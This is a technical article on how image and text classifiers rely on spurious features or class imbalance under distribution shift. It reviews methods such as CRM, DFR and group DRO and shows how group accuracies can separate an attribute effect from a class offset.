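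In most cases, the accuracy of standard models fell by more than 30% when they were tested on new subtypes instead of familiar ones. To check that the tasks were fair, Santurkar and colleagues showed people images from two unnamed classes and asked them to sort new images between the two. People lost only a little accuracy on unseen subtypes. The best network was more accurate than people on familiar subtypes but less accurate on new ones.

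Refitting the last layer on images of the new subtypes recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy. The network's features were evidently useful for animals and objects it had never seen, but the last layer had learned to combine them only for familiar ones. Refitting helps diagnose the problem more than fix it, because it requires the examples that were missing from training. Training against small adversarial changes or with parts of the image erased didn't require those examples, but it increased the share of accuracy retained under the shift by only a few percentage points.

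A Dalmatian is a dog in both training and test data, so breed is not a spurious feature here. The network's representation of dogs is too narrow, and training it to ignore a suspected shortcut could even worsen its performance. Models trained on images with altered textures, which were meant to make them rely on shape, did consistently worse after last-layer refitting, and Santurkar and colleagues suggest that texture may be an important feature for these tasks.

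### Missing combinations

A model may also have seen an attribute value in training, but never with a particular class. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) gives the example of a model that has seen yellow apples and green bananas and must recognise a green apple. According to the paper, researchers have no standard way to test this ability.

Suppose a training set contains landbirds on both backgrounds and waterbirds on water, but no waterbirds on land. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, show when these three groups are enough to work out the fourth. They assume that the log-probability of an image $x$ splits into a part for the class $y$ and a part for the attribute $a$:

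$$\ln p(x \mid y, a) = -E_1(x, y) - E_2(x, a) - \ln Z(y, a),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding and subtracting the three known groups then gives the missing one:

$$\ln p(x \mid \text{waterbird, land}) = \ln p(x \mid \text{landbird, land}) - \ln p(x \mid \text{landbird, water}) + \ln p(x \mid \text{waterbird, water}) + \text{constant}.$$

In other words, changing the background from water to land must have the same effect whichever bird is in the picture. That is plausible for Waterbirds, where the birds are pasted onto the backgrounds, but less so for real photographs, where water hides a swimming duck's legs.

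The CRM method trains a classifier to predict class and attribute together by adding two sets of scores. It then treats all groups as equally likely and calculates the missing group's constant from the training images. Without that calculation, worst-group accuracy fell by about 23 points on both Waterbirds and CelebA. CRM also needs attribute labels for all its training data.

Mahajan and colleagues removed each group in turn from training and validation and averaged the resulting worst-group accuracies:

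| Dataset | Standard, all groups | Standard, one missing | Group DRO, all groups | Group DRO, one missing | CRM, all groups | CRM, one missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.3 | 43.0 | 87.3 | 42.3 | 86.0 | 78.7 |
| CelebA | 52.0 | 39.0 | 91.0 | 67.8 | 89.0 | 81.8 |
| MetaShift | 63.0 | 60.5 | 80.7 | 63.8 | 74.7 | 73.4 |
| MultiNLI | 68.0 | 7.5 | 57.0 | 34.3 | 74.7 | 58.7 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 | 55.9 | 64.7 | 61.6 | 70.0 | 67.9 |

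Group DRO lost its whole advantage on Waterbirds, as expected, because it can only reweight groups that are in the training data. CRM lost much less. A method that corrects scores for group frequencies also performed reasonably well, reaching 77.3% on Waterbirds. On NICO++, where 23 of the 360 combinations are missing from the start, CRM scored 40.3% against 35.3% for standard training, but with a standard error of 4.3 points.

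The averages hide large differences between the groups removed. On CelebA, standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 52.0%. Removing blond women cut this to 4.0%, while removing men who are not blond raised it to 86.7%. In the second case, every man left in the training set was blond, so being male perfectly predicted the label "blond", yet the network still did well on men with other hair colours. Only 1.4% of the remaining images showed men, so using sex to predict hair colour did little to reduce the training loss. The removal also eliminated the association between being male and not being blond, which had lowered accuracy on blond men.

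Another approach is to generate the missing images. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) trains an image generator to treat attributes as independent, so that it can produce images of blond women even when its training data contains none. Classifiers trained on the generated images outperformed established methods for subpopulation shift. According to the paper, collecting images of every combination is infeasible, since CelebA's 40 binary attributes alone allow over a trillion combinations.

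### When the correlation is perfect

If all waterbirds are on water and all landbirds are on land, two of the four groups are missing, and the subtraction above no longer works. Mahajan and colleagues prove that their method can fill in a missing group only if a chain of training groups connects its class to its attribute value, with each group in the chain sharing a class or an attribute value with the next. No such chain exists here, because waterbirds on water and landbirds on land share neither a class nor an attribute value.

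We can add any function of the image to the waterbird part of the formula and subtract it from the water part without changing the prediction for waterbirds on water, but the prediction for waterbirds on land changes. Both versions of the formula fit the training data equally well, so more images of the same two groups can't determine which is right.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) quadrupled the number of training images and still saw accuracy drop by 60–80% on unseen combinations. Each attribute value occurred in only one combination, which is a perfect correlation, so the result doesn't show that more data would fail when the correlation is weaker.

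Uselis and colleagues varied the number of combinations in the training data. Accuracy on unseen combinations was no better than chance when training covered less than 10% of all combinations, reached 60–80% at moderate coverage, and exceeded 90% on most datasets once training covered more than three quarters. These figures are somewhat inflated because they chose the best version of each model using the test set. Pretrained networks did better than networks trained from scratch, but they also improved as coverage grew.

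When the correlation is perfect, information about which feature matters has to come from outside the training set. Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, supply it as pairs of images that show the same bird on both backgrounds. Their method penalises a network for treating the two images differently, and it shrinks the ordinary training step whenever too many pairs get conflicting predictions.

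With 124 pairs, the method reached 86.3% worst-group accuracy on a version of Waterbirds in which bird type and background are perfectly correlated. Standard training reached 37.9%, and the best earlier method reached 56.7%. When Surner and colleagues made the background the label and the bird the spurious feature, the method reached 86.7%. The correlation is perfect in both tasks, so the network could learn which feature to ignore only from the pairs.

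The comparison is not quite even, though, because one image in each pair belongs to a missing group, and the earlier methods had no such images. The usual Waterbirds training set has 240 images in its two small groups, and Idrissi and colleagues reached 87.6% on it by resampling groups. A few exceptions to the correlation may therefore raise worst-group accuracy about as much as a special training method does. Good pairs are also hard to make for some attributes. On the ordinary CelebA data, Surner and colleagues used an image editor to change a person's sex, but this often altered other features too. Worst-group accuracy reached 74.7%, below the 81.1% they list for Just Train Twice.

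*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of attribute. A vision-language model lists keywords for each training image, and a statistical test picks the keyword most informative about each class. An image editor then changes either that attribute or the class. On a version of Waterbirds in which background and class are perfectly correlated, accuracy on birds with the unusual background rose from 21.7% to 58.3%, while accuracy on birds with the usual background fell from 95.1% to 91.5%. One reweighting method reached 63.1% on the unusual backgrounds but only 48.4% on the usual ones.

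BiasEdit gets its outside information from the pretrained models and from the class names, which are excluded from the keywords it considers as possible biases. Its statistical test measures only association, so if "webbed feet" were the most informative keyword for waterbirds, the method would try to edit out a core feature.

### What a low worst-group score means in these cases

A model that fails on night pictures only because it was trained on too few of them should make errors in both directions, classifying some waterbirds as landbirds and some landbirds as waterbirds. If nearly all the errors go one way, an association between night and one class, or a class offset, is a more likely cause. Describing a shortage of examples as reliance on a spurious feature suggests training the model to ignore darkness, but it would still be unable to recognize birds in the dark without more night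 pictures.

An attribute value that never occurs in training has no association with any label there, but a model can still misclassify examples with that value because it relies on a related feature. For example, a network that has learned to associate strong colour with tumours at three hospitals may misread slides from a fourth that uses more stain. Accuracy would also be low if the extra stain hid the cells, so low accuracy alone doesn't establish the cause.

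Missing combinations are the hardest to interpret because the description is sometimes correct for them. In one of Uselis and colleagues' experiments, each of three digits occurred in two of three colours. On the missing pairs, digit accuracy fell by about 78%, from almost perfect to well below the one-in-three chance level. The colour in each missing pair had occurred only with the other two digits, so a network that used colour would tend to rule out the right answer. Yet in each of their datasets, accuracy on at least one property fell only slightly in the same test, by 3% in the smallest case.

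## Testing whether a gain came from less use of the spurious feature

A model's worst-group accuracy can rise because it uses the spurious feature less or because it is less biased towards the common class. These two changes affect the other three groups differently, so the four group accuracies are often enough for a rough diagnosis, which more direct tests can confirm or overturn.

### Estimating the attribute effect and the class offset

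Suppose a classifier gives each input a score and compares it with a threshold to choose between two labels. In a simple model, a group's accuracy is

$$\Phi(m \pm \beta \pm b),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $m$ is the strength of the core feature, $\beta$ is the attribute effect and $b$ is the class offset. The sign of $\beta$ is plus for groups with their class's usual attribute and minus for groups with the unusual one. The sign of $b$ is plus for the common class and minus for the rare class. (This simplifies Pan and colleagues' formula, and $\beta$ and $b$ correspond to the attribute and class parts of the log-odds.)

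Take $m = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $b = 0.75$. The table shows the accuracies in percent, and what happens if a method removes only the class offset or only the attribute effect:

| Group | At the start | Offset removed | Attribute effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common class, usual attribute | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Common class, unusual attribute | 96.0 | 84.1 | 99.7 |
| Rare class, usual attribute | 98.8 | 99.9 | 89.4 |
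| Rare class, unusual attribute | 59.9 | 84.1 | 89.4 |

Removing the offset raises worst-group accuracy from 60% to 84%, although the model still uses the attribute just as much. It also lowers accuracy by 12 points for the common class with the unusual attribute. Removing the attribute effect instead raises worst-group accuracy to 89%. This correction improves accuracy for the common class with the unusual attribute but lowers it for the rare class with the usual attribute, because the attribute was helping the model classify that group.

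To estimate the quantities from real results, convert each accuracy to $z = \Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$ and number the groups in the order of the table. Then

$$\beta = \frac{z_1 - z_2 + z_3 - z_4}{4}, \qquad b = \frac{z_1 + z_2 - z_3 - z_4}{4},$$

and $m$ is the average of the four. A fourth combination provides a check:

$$h = \frac{z_1 - z_2 - z_3 + z_4}{4}.$$

In Waterbirds, groups 1 and 4 are on land and groups 2 and 3 are on water, so $h$ measures whether one background makes both kinds of bird harder to classify. The simple model assumes that $h$ is zero. A value far from zero may mean that one attribute value is rare in training or makes images harder to read.

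The calculation also assumes that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every group, and that the groups differ only in label and attribute. The last assumption is doubtful for photographs of people. An accuracy of exactly 100% has no finite $z$, and estimates of $z$ are imprecise for small groups. Since the unit is the spread of the scores, noisier scores can also shrink $\beta$, but they should shrink $m$ too.

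### Last-layer retraining on birds and on skin images

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, published the accuracy of all four groups before and after DFR. They did not make the calculations below, which are a reading of their figures. These are the results for Waterbirds, averaged over five runs:

| | Before | After |
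|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |
| Core feature, $m$ | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Attribute effect, $\beta$ | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Class offset, $b$ | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Check, $h$ | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The attribute effect fell by about four fifths, the offset almost vanished, and the strength of the core feature did not change. Both groups with unusual backgrounds gained accuracy and both groups with usual backgrounds lost a little, as one would expect if the background mattered less. The simple model also fits well, since $h$ is close to zero.

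Even here, the offset accounts for part of the gain. Changing only $b$ to its new value would have raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 72.9% to about 83%, and changing only $\beta$ would have raised it to about 88%.

The second dataset consists of skin photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, and the task is to tell malignant from benign cases. Coloured patches are visible on the skin in 46% of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. Le and colleagues added patches to some malignant validation and test images to create the missing group. They obtained these accuracies:

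| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

If the first model had used patches as evidence of a benign case, adding a patch should have made malignant cases harder. Accuracy was 64.4% without a patch and 65.0% with one, a difference far smaller than the 5.2-point spread between runs. The low score therefore does not look like reliance on patches. The worst group had no patches at all, and their absence is, if anything, evidence for the right label. A more likely cause is class imbalance, since the training set has about 7.5 benign images for every malignant one. (Patches may still have contributed to the perfect score on benign images, though those images could also be easier for other reasons.)

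Among images without patches, the average $z$ of the two classes fell only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.92, but the lean shifted from 0.61 towards benign to 0.16 towards malignant. Moving the decision threshold would have had almost the same effect. On the assumptions above, moving the original model's threshold until both classes had equal accuracy would have given about 83% accuracy in the worst group.

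This would have been better than retraining. Le and colleagues report that retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, but those figures are for the group that was worst before retraining. After retraining, the worst group is benign images without patches, at 77.7%.

The retrained model does seem to respond to patches, but differently than before. Its accuracy is higher with a patch than without one in both classes, so the check $h$ is about 0.5 and the simple model no longer fits. The retrained layer may have learned to distinguish added patches from original ones, since the only patches on the malignant images used for retraining were added ones. Le and colleagues did not test this.

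Their own evidence comes from activation maps, which mark the regions of an image that contribute most to a score. In their examples, the highlighted region shifted from the patch towards the lesion after retraining, but some maps still highlighted the patch as well. They also examined individual features of the network. Some responded only to patches, and retraining gave those a weight of zero. Some responded only to lesions. Others responded to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when there was one, and retraining kept some of these.

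Retraining zeroed 96% of the final layer's weights on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. A layer with few nonzero weights can still depend on a mixed feature, so these percentages do not establish that the model ignores patches.

Le and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to other datasets and that the maps may be inaccurate. Attention to the lesion also doesn't guarantee a sound diagnosis, because doctors consider specific properties such as asymmetry, border and colour. We also can't tell from a map of where a feature responds whether that response changes the model's prediction.

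### Changing only the attribute

The most direct test is to change only the attribute in an input and see whether the prediction changes. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, built models that make this easy. One predicts whether a person in a CelebA portrait is wearing lipstick, using the photograph and a separate input for whether the person is wearing earrings. Its ordinary accuracy was 83.5%, which fell to 66.7% when they set the earrings input to the worse value for each person. The photograph stayed the same, so the drop measures the model's use of the earrings input.

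These models also provide a check on the four-accuracy calculation. The group accuracies give $\beta \approx 0.58$ for the model with the earrings input and 0.16, instead of zero, for a model trained without it. The second model may still detect earrings in the photographs, or people with unusual combinations may be harder to classify for other reasons. A $\beta$ of about 0.15 is therefore weak evidence that a model still relies on the spurious feature. The estimated offset also fell, from 0.46 to 0.22, so a single change to a model can alter both quantities.

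Most attributes are not separate inputs, and someone has to edit them. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this for text. A language model proposes surface patterns that might go with a label, such as a negation word in the second sentence of a MultiNLI pair, and writes each pattern as a small program. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label. A language model then edits sentences to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label, and a second language model checks the result. The measure is the average of

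$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x),$$

where $x'$ is the edited version of $x$ and $y$ is the label that goes with the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as used if its removal lowers this probability by more than 3 points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

By this test, BERT used nine of ten patterns in MultiNLI, and RoBERTa, a similar language model, used six. Removing words shared by the two sentences lowered BERT's probability of "entailment" by 15 points, and removing negation lowered its probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points. Both models were trained on the same sentences, so counting patterns in the data could not have revealed the difference between them.

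However, a failed test doesn't prove that a model doesn't use a pattern. The pattern that neither model appeared to use has "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other. Of the ten patterns, it has the strongest association with a label (an odds ratio of 10), and Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as proof that a strong association need not lead to use. But removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation did. The main difference is that they had only 27 edited pairs for this pattern, compared with 421 for negation. They estimate that the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

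Redundant evidence can also hide a model's use of a feature. On two collections of film reviews, the test detected no use by BERT of any of the 13 sentiment patterns it could check, with average shifts below 1 point. Ravuru and Srivastava argue that this result is correct, because words such as "terrible" express the sentiment the model is supposed to detect. Yet it would be odd for a sentiment classifier not to use such words. An edited review must stay negative, so it still contains other negative evidence, and a model that is already almost certain will barely change its answer.

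The edits can also change more than intended. Ravuru and Srivastava note that an edit cannot hold every other property of a text fixed, and that removing several patterns together overstates the effect of each. A human reviewer found that 94 of a sample of 100 accepted edits preserved the label.

The test also does not establish that a feature is spurious. In toxic comment detection, removing insults such as "idiot" caused the largest shift, lowering the probability of "toxic" by about 67 points, but insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic.

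### Test sets built against the shortcut

Another approach is to collect new examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, as in HANS, a test set for models trained on MultiNLI. Its sentence pairs share most of their words, but the second sentence often doesn't follow from the first. Standard BERT reached about 52% on HANS, where chance is 50%. The best correction in Ravuru and Srivastava's comparison gives less weight to training examples that surface patterns alone can classify. It raised accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points, to 65.0%.

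A model can also score high on a test set like HANS by being more reluctant to answer "entailment". All the pairs in HANS share many words, so this reluctance and putting less weight on shared words have similar effects. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs helps to separate them, because a large increase in reluctance should lower it. It fell by less than 1.2 points, so less reliance on word overlap is the more likely explanation. The test measures reliance only on the shortcuts that HANS covers.

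The same ambiguity affects some worst-group tests. For CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava used 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. They compared two versions of the same correction method, one using their own patterns and the other using single words statistically associated with toxicity. Their version was more accurate on all eight non-toxic groups and less accurate on all eight toxic ones. They interpret this as stronger suppression of the link between identity and toxicity, but a general tendency to predict "non-toxic" would produce the same results. The comments in all 16 groups mention an identity, so distinguishing the two explanations requires comments that don't.

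Drawings that vary in only a few properties allow a complete test. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* includes a dataset called Squares, in which each image is a small square on a plain background. The label depends on whether the square is dark or bright, and the background's brightness is the spurious feature. The researchers could create images with every combination of the two brightnesses and plot the network's answers, with the square's brightness on the horizontal axis. If the network ignored the background, the boundary between its two answers would be vertical.

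They trained networks from scratch on 800 images with equal classes. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class has its usual background. In the asymmetric version, one class has both backgrounds equally often and 98% of the other has the same one. They then applied five corrections. Besides DFR and group DRO, these were P-ClArC, which removes the direction in the network's features that represents the attribute, RR-ClArC, which penalises sensitivity to that direction, and CFKD. CFKD edits images until the network changes its answer, and a teacher model then labels the edited images for further training. These are the accuracies in percent:

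| | Symmetric, average of groups | Symmetric, worst group | Asymmetric, average of groups | Asymmetric, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.1 | 1.8 | 68.1 | 12.0 |
| DFR | 52.1 | 4.8 | 73.9 | 50.0 |
| Group DRO | 61.3 | 50.3 | 77.1 | 58.8 |
| P-ClArC | 78.6 | 37.3 | 85.2 | 63.0 |
| RR-ClArC | 79.6 | 53.6 | 92.4 | 81.0 |
| CFKD | 94.5 | 88.3 | 91.5 | 78.0 |

On asymmetric Squares, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 12.0% to 50.0%, but the boundary moved only slightly towards the vertical and still depended heavily on the background. The other three groups lost about 5 points of accuracy on average. The gain came mostly from a small shift in the boundary, not from correcting an imbalance in the training labels, since the classes were equal in size.

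In the symmetric results, group DRO scored higher than P-ClArC on the worst group but much lower on average. The plots show that P-ClArC corrected many of the unusual images without harming the usual ones, while group DRO produced an irregular boundary and errors in the common groups. A coin toss would score 50% in every group without using the background, so a rise in worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 50.3% can reflect a loss of useful information as much as a gain. In the simple model, that loss would appear as a fall in $m$.

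The ranking calls for some caution, partly because the researchers chose settings using only two validation images for each small group. DFR was also at a disadvantage because it retrained on 32 images that the network had already learned instead of held-out data. CFKD's teacher had trained on data without the spurious correlation, which gave CFKD outside information that the other methods lacked.

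### Varying class ratio and correlation separately

A developer can test which problem a method corrects by training on four versions of a dataset, with equal or unequal classes and with or without the spurious correlation, and comparing the method with standard training on each. If the method reduces reliance on the spurious attribute, it should help when the correlation is present, even if the classes are equal. If it mainly corrects a class offset, it should help when the classes are unequal, even if there is no correlation.

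In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) ran part of this design on UrbanCars. The task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, usually match the class. They left CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, unchanged and learned a linear transformation of its features. The transformation pushes apart the most similar images from different classes, because those images usually share a background or object.

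A linear classifier on the original features scored 38.7% in the worst group, where both cues mislead. After the transformation it scored 81.2%, averaged over three runs. The training classes were balanced, and the classifier used weights that equalise the classes both before and after the transformation, so class imbalance in this dataset cannot explain the gain.

Mertia and colleagues then changed the class ratio and left the correlations as they were. They classified the transformed features in two ways, with a linear classifier and by similarity to text descriptions of the classes:

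| Class ratio | Linear classifier | Similarity to text |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 83.9 | 66.1 |
| 70:30 | 80.7 | 87.1 |
| 90:10 | 80.6 | 66.1 |

They conclude that the method does not depend on balanced classes. The linear classifier's results are consistent with that, but they don't show how much the method corrects at each ratio, because there is no result for the original features at 70:30 or 90:10. The class weights in the linear classifier may also have compensated for most of the imbalance.

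Each score comes from a single run, and the scores move in steps of about 1.6 points, which suggests that the group has 62 test images. If so, the fall from 83.9% to 80.7% is a difference of two images. The text-based results are too erratic to interpret. The 66.1% at equal classes also conflicts with an average of 81.2% reported elsewhere in the paper, and both 66.1% values contradict the paper's statement that accuracy stayed above twice 38.7%, which is 77.4%.

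Even a full version of this design can mislead if the smallest group changes size. With 1,000 images, equal classes and exceptions making up 5% of each class, the smallest groups have 25 images each. If the class ratio changes to 90:10, the smallest group has 5. A drop in worst-group accuracy could then come from the class ratio or from having too few examples, so the experimenter should keep the smallest group the same size wherever possible.

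### Examining the network's features

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the attribute from a network's internal features. If the probe succeeds, the features contain information about the attribute, but the final layer may not use that information. DFR leaves the features unchanged, so a probe would give the same result before and after retraining, however much the model's reliance on the attribute had changed.

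A better measure combines the probe with the model's output. The reproducibility study describes concept activation vectors, which do this in three steps. The researcher collects the internal activations for examples of one class with and without the attribute, finds the direction $v$ that separates them, and calculates

$$S = \nabla_a f(a) \cdot v,$$

where $f(a)$ is the class score as a function of the activations $a$. $S$ estimates how fast the score changes as the activations move in the attribute's direction. Using examples of only one class keeps the direction from also representing the label.

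The result depends on finding the right direction. With only eight training images in the smallest group, the direction may partly represent the core feature or chance details of those images. The result also depends on the layer. The study's two versions of the blond-hair task have the same attribute, but removing the direction worked best after a different layer in each. Removing it right after the first layer helped slightly on one version, but on the other it did more harm than at any other layer.

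Removing a direction can also damage the model, so a drop in accuracy after removal doesn't prove that the model was using only the attribute. In Ravuru and Srivastava's comparison, a method that erases the directions associated with surface patterns lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs by about 15 points. On film reviews, where those patterns are part of the task, it lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%.

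Activation maps and similar methods show which parts of an image a model uses, but averaging the maps can hide a shortcut that occurs in only some images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore grouped the maps of individual images and found several distinct patterns within one dataset. To test the maps, they masked the regions associated with the task. Accuracy fell substantially, which is evidence that those regions mattered. However, a grey rectangle is unlike anything in the training data, so masking could disturb a model even where it covers nothing useful.

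### When removing a spurious feature does harm

A model can rely less on a spurious feature and still serve some groups worse. Khani and Liang compared their lipstick classifier with a version trained without the earrings input:

| Group | Share of test set | With earrings input | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3 | 59.1 |
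| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5 | 82.5 |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 26 points, but about two thirds of people belonged to groups that lost accuracy. The losses can be much larger. When Khani and Liang replaced identity terms with a neutral token in a toxic-comment classifier, accuracy on comments containing the word "gay" fell by 40 points for toxic comments and rose by 19 points for non-toxic ones.

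Part of such a loss is unsurprising, because the attribute no longer helps the groups where it agrees with the label. Khani and Liang show that accuracy can fall for a less obvious reason, even when the core features determine the label completely. Suppose there are two core features and

$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2, \qquad s = z_1 + k z_2,$$

where $y$ is the value to predict, $s$ is the spurious feature and $k$ is a fixed number. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many sets of weights fit it, and training chooses the one with the smallest sum of squares, as simple forms of gradient descent tend to do.

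Without $s$, the model learns to predict $2z_1$ and ignores $z_2$, which never varied in training. With $s$, it gives $z_1$ and $s$ a weight of 1 each and predicts

$$z_1 + s = 2z_1 + k z_2.$$

The true weight of $z_2$ is 2, so the spurious feature makes the model more accurate on examples where $z_2$ varies if $k$ is between 0 and 4, and less accurate if $k$ is below 0 or above 4. With more core features, the same spurious feature can raise accuracy for groups that differ in one of them and lower it for groups that differ in another. Khani and Liang prove that both outcomes remain possible even when the data is balanced so that $s$ and $y$ are unrelated.

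Removing one shortcut can also increase reliance on another. In the lipstick task, a model that received hair colour as an input lost 15.4 points when the earrings input took its worst value. Without hair colour, the model lost 16.8 points, and accuracy on people with only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

The failure was much larger on UrbanCars, where PRISM lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.7% to 3.2%. PRISM uses a language model to guess which attributes are spurious, then removes them from CLIP's features. Even when given the correct names of both attributes, it reached only 17.7%. Mertia and colleagues suggest that the directions for the background and the object overlap, so removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use.

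These harms depend on the data and the method. Khani and Liang trained on only 500 to 1,000 labelled examples, and in one of their experiments the gap between the two kinds of model shrank as the training set grew. In the lipstick task, they also had the original model label 50,000 more portraits, then trained a new model on them without the earrings input. This recovered most of the lost average accuracy, bringing it to 83.2%, and kept nearly all of the gain in worst-group accuracy, which was 58.7%.

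### When the cause of a gain doesn't matter

If a developer's goal is accurate predictions for every group, it doesn't matter whether a gain came from the attribute effect or the class offset, as long as only the groups' proportions will change and the decision threshold stays fixed. The minimax guarantee covers such changes in proportions. A clinic that wants to miss fewer cancers, for example, may reasonably welcome the retrained skin model even if patches had nothing to do with its improvement.

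The cause of the gain still affects which correction is worth making. If the gain is mainly a change of offset, moving the original model's threshold takes less work than retraining and makes the tradeoff easier to see. If half of the benign test images have no patch, as Le and colleagues list, retraining found about 100 more cancers among images without patches and produced about 275 more false alarms. A clinic can choose that balance directly by setting a threshold, without the group labels needed for retraining.

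The reply fails when the attribute itself may change. In the worked example, removing the offset gave a worst-group accuracy of 84% with $\beta$ still at 1. If the attribute became 50% stronger, for example because a new hospital's scanner left a more visible mark, worst-group accuracy would fall to 69%, while the model with no attribute effect would stay at 89%.

The first model's gain can also disappear when someone else sets the threshold. A hospital with fewer cases of a disease might move the threshold back to reduce false alarms, which would restore the original offset and return the model to 60%. At the same threshold, the model that ignores the attribute would still score 89%.
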